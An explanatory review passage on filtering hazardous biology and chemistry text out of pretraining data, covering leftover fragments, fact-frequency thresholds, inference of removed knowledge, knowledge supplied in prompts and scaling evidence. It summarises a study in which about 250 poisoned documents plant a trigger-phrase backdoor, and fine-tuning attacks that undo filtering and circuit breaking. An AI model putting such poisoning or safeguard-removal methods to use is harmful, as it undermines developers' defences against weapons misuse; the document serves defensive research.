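The best argument for judging a book as a whole is that some passages make sense only with information from elsewhere in it. For example, a procedure in chapter 9 might refer to "the second strain in Table 3" when that table is in chapter 2. A classifier given only the procedure or only the table could label it harmless. Qin and colleagues note that documents often refer to concepts without defining them, and propose retrieving the missing definitions to make each text self-contained.

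Deleting whole books solves this problem only if at least one chunk looks hazardous on its own. If none does, O'Brien and colleagues' rule keeps the entire book, just as a chunk filter would. A better remedy is to give the classifier more context, such as the table of contents and any tables or definitions that a passage cites. The developer can provide this context without adding it to the training text.

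If a classifier flags a hazardous procedure in a book but not the table it refers to, removing only the flagged passage leaves the table in the training data. A reviewer who follows the cross-references could remove both and keep the unrelated chapters. Deleting the whole book makes more sense when its hazardous parts are too numerous or too closely connected to separate, which is more likely in a specialized manual than in a general textbook.

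## Whether leftover fragments restore the missing knowledge

A leftover table or paragraph matters only if it helps the model gain knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. The model can learn this knowledge from passages the filter missed, work it out from related text the developer kept, or read it in a prompt or search result after training. Whether the developer filters by source, document or passage has the most effect on what the model learns from missed passages, and no effect on what it reads in prompts.

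### What missed passages teach

GPT-2 learned basic French from a few quoted phrases, so even short fragments can teach a model something. Research in 2023 found that tokens in the same document differ greatly in how much they affect a model. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if training had given a piece of text slightly more weight. Rathi and Radford note that some influential text did not contain the knowledge in question. A short leftover passage could therefore carry much of what a document teaches.

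Rathi and Radford's results suggest that scattered fragments often teach little. Their token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, so if its recall was similar, it missed about a tenth of the medical tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model trained on about 36 billion tokens. Medical text in the documents they flagged made up about 9% of the corpus, so the filter probably missed at least 300 million medical tokens. Even so, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical papers only about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The filtered models could produce medical words but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

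Models may have learned more from the fragments than these tests showed. Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model caught up at predicting medical papers after about 230,000 tokens of fine-tuning, less than a thousandth of the text that Rathi and Radford's filter probably missed. A model that relearns so quickly may have kept some knowledge it could not yet use. But it may have learned mainly the style of medical papers during fine-tuning, since one of the smaller models still did much worse on medical exams at the same point.

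Developers can't easily check how much hazardous text they have missed. Anthropic manually reviewed samples of the text its weapons classifier had flagged and found that they matched what it wanted to remove, but this kind of review can't find hazardous text that the classifier let through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

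### How often a fact has to appear

Models often fail to learn facts that appear rarely. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this with short biographies of invented people, each of whom had five facts, such as a birth city and an employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned only if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

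As the share of biographies in the training text increased, the models went abruptly from learning almost nothing to learning most of the facts. A model with 410 million parameters scored near zero at a 30% share and 80% at a 40% share. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

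Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A model reduces its overall error most by storing what comes up most often, so a rare fact may not be worth the space. A larger model has room for rarer facts. They derive this relationship:

- Threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ *M*^(1 + α)

Here *M* is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly error on web text falls as models grow. They estimated α at 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28, and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of public models, although the exponent varied between families. For this comparison, they used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often facts appear online.

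This relationship gives a rough idea of how much leftover hazardous text is too much. If a filter with 90% recall misses hazardous text evenly, it cuts the frequency of every hazardous fact to a tenth. The next table estimates how much larger a model would then have to be to learn those facts.

| Recall | Frequency of each hazardous fact | Increase in model size that offsets the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
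| 90% | One-tenth | About 7× |
| 99% | One-hundredth | About 55× |
| 99.9% | One-thousandth | About 400× |

These figures come from experiments with invented biographies and fairly small models. Real filters also miss some kinds of text more than others, so one with high overall recall may still leave every description of a particular technique in the corpus. But a technique that appears in only a few papers may be too rare for a small model to learn even without a filter. This is less reassuring for the largest models, because if the same exponent held, a trillion-parameter model could learn facts roughly 8,000 times rarer than a 410-million-parameter model could.

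Rathi and Radford's token filter did better than this estimate. With recall of about 90%, the filtered model should have matched an unfiltered one about a seventh of its size, but it predicted medical text only as well as one about an eightieth of its size. Predicting medical text is different from recalling facts, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, when placeholders surround a phrase the filter missed, the model lacks context that would help it interpret the phrase. A document filter leaves the passages it misses intact, and the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one more than a sixth of its size.

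### Copies and summaries

The threshold applies to each fact separately, so the number of surviving copies of a fact can matter more than the total amount of leftover text. Gu and colleagues showed this by deleting half of the biographies while keeping the share of biographical text in the training data the same, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. A model that had learned almost nothing from the full set got 37% of the answers right with the reduced set.

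A developer could cause the same problem by replacing filtered text with more text on the same subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the annealing data for their weak filter, so any hazardous facts the classifier missed in the added documents would have appeared more often. The filtered models still scored far below the unfiltered one on proxy knowledge, so the effect was probably small in that case.

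Models can also learn facts efficiently from condensed text. In an experiment with Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added entries that listed only a person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the overall share of biographical text fixed, so each fact appeared more often. When the entries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

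A model could learn more per token from a figure caption, an abstract or a table row than from the full paper. A passage filter that catches a paper's long methods section but misses its summary table may have high recall in tokens and still leave the most useful part in the data. Recall measurements should ideally count the distinct hazardous facts that survive filtering, as well as the tokens.

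### Why a few poisoned documents can be enough

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could train a language model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text.

The poisoned documents all taught the same simple association, and ordinary text gave the model little reason to respond to the trigger in any other way. The model that saw biographies 3,000 times and learned almost none of them had far more to learn, because the 320,000 biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts. A laboratory method is more like the biographies, because it has many details, each of which may appear in only a few documents and in different words. The poisoning result therefore shows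 that a model can learn from a tiny share of its data, but not that 250 missed documents would teach it a working procedure.

The two studies agree better on how the risk changes with scale. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text. By Gu and colleagues' measurements, the model can learn facts 14 times rarer, so the number of copies it needs of each fact falls by only about 30%. But if the extra text comes from similar web pages and the filter's recall stays the same, the filter will miss ten times as many copies. A filter that works for a small corpus may therefore leave too many copies in a large one.

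### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also infer a missing fact from text that doesn't state it. In the 2024 "Connecting the Dots" experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could later identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns.

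*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this and later work as evidence that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered information. This evidence favors deleting whole documents. If a passage filter removes a paper's method but leaves its introduction, results and discussion, a model may still learn from those sections what the method achieved and which approaches failed. Deleting the whole paper removes those clues, although other papers may repeat them. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of inference on harmless puzzles, so it is unclear how large the risk is for hazardous science.

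O'Brien and colleagues found that training on false biology can raise a filtered model's test scores. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers behind WMDP-Bio with incorrect information, hoping that training on the rewrites would further suppress the real knowledge. One set of rewrites made changes that a nonexpert would not notice, and the other made radical changes. Neither set clearly improved on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. The result suggests that surrounding text can restore part of a test score without restoring the exact facts a filter removed.

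Experiments with protein models show more directly that models can learn some of the missing abilities from permitted data. In Maiwald and colleagues' two largest models, removing viral proteins from the training data harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how they affect the virus's fitness. All proteins follow the same physical rules when they fold, so a model can probably learn much about stability from non-viral proteins, but fitness depends on factors more specific to viruses.

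*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit. It assumes that the harmful documents are drawn independently of the safe ones. If a filter removes every harmful document, the trained model's parameters contain no information about that particular set of documents:

- I(harmful documents; model parameters) = 0

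Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A filter with perfect recall guarantees only that the model did not learn from the removed documents. The model may still know a lot about the harmful task, because safe documents can teach it relevant facts and skills.

The same work challenges a common test of whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject, which measures how slowly the model learns that subject during fine-tuning. The researchers adjusted some of the attention-layer parameters in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its outputs stayed the same, but it learned more slowly than the strongly filtered model. Slow learning therefore does not prove that a filter caught everything, because an unfiltered model can also learn slowly for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

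A capable enough model might also work out a filtered method from general chemistry and biology, as its inventors did. Filtering by source, document or passage does not prevent this, because the model needs the same general knowledge and reasoning for harmless research. Removing them would make the model much less useful.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering offers the least protection when someone gives the model the missing text. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers then tested the models with and without the abstracts.

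The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activity on hazardous subjects, made it harder for the models to use the text, even when it contained the answer. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack than filtering alone. But every defense failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

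Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than carrying out a laboratory project, so this test does not show that the filtered models could use a long technical protocol. It does show why changing the filtering unit cannot help. Whether a developer removes sites, documents or single tokens, the filter controls only what the model reads during training, and every filter tries to preserve the general reading and ordinary science that let the model understand a new passage.

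In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this weakness might add little risk, because someone with a search tool could read the hazardous text without a model's help. O'Brien has since said that this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. AI agents can now save a lot of work even for people who know how to do it themselves. An agent that can search the web may also find the missing text without the user supplying it.

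Protein models may have a similar weakness. Some look up related proteins while making a prediction, which Maiwald and colleagues expect could make filtering less effective. They tested only a design without this lookup.

Rathi and Radford see one advantage in forcing a filtered model to rely on text it has just read. The model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give a separate safety classifier more chances to detect what it was doing. This helps only when a developer runs the model and can monitor it, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

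### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from a few examples that the filter missed. If so, filtering would become more effective as models grow and then less effective again, a pattern known as "U-shaped" scaling. A few examples in a prompt could also teach such models what was filtered out. Studies of models with up to 5 billion parameters have not found this decline in effectiveness.

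| Study | Largest model | Effect of filtering as models grew |
|---|---:|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical performance fell further behind, especially with token filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss of medical exam knowledge stayed about the same with document filtering and grew with token filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Performance on viral proteins fell further behind |
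| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Models learned excluded subjects less well and became harder to retrain |

Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter token filter for their largest model, so their result for token filtering is weaker evidence than it looks. Their document filter was not harder to undo in larger models. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, the smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning and the largest needed about 100,000, although the largest had trained on nine times as much text.

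Roland and colleagues trained the largest model of the four studies. They kept the restricted subjects at 1% of the size of the general dataset, so filtering removed more restricted text from the larger models' training data. They also fine-tuned every model on the same amount of data, so the attack was smaller relative to a larger model's training. That could explain part of the apparent increase in resistance.

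Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more text to recover from filtering, though they had expected them to need less. Larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had left them further behind. In their study, the share of pretraining needed to restore text prediction rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell. One likely reason for the difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

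These comparisons mostly measure how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one of the same size. That gap can grow even while the filtered models improve. The filtered protein models got better at judging viral mutations with size, just more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If a certain level of knowledge is dangerous, a large filtered model could reach it even as the gap widened.

Evidence from larger language models is less encouraging but also less detailed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, whose larger model has about 120 billion parameters. The paper also concludes that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics. The gpt-oss result could reflect the models' size, a poor filter or a target that was too narrow, but developers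 disclose too little to tell which.

Anthropic considered filtering as a defense against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was unsuitable. Removing only text directly related to the weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and the company thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful for science. It also expected models to depend less on memorized knowledge as they got better at doing their own research.

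O'Brien responded that outsiders needed more evidence before drawing a general conclusion. Anthropic had not explained how carefully it had filtered the data, whether it had replaced the deleted text with harmless biology, or whether it had tested the models on exam questions or practical tasks. O'Brien agreed that a narrow subject would be hard to remove precisely with simple filters. But most users might not need advanced knowledge of that subject, so a developer could give them a filtered model and train a separate copy on the removed text for registered scientists.

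The two sides disagree partly because they compare filtering with different alternatives. Anthropic can put classifiers around a model it runs itself, so it can leave more knowledge in the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on those classifiers, and an imperfect filter may still delay misuse longer than any safeguard added after training.
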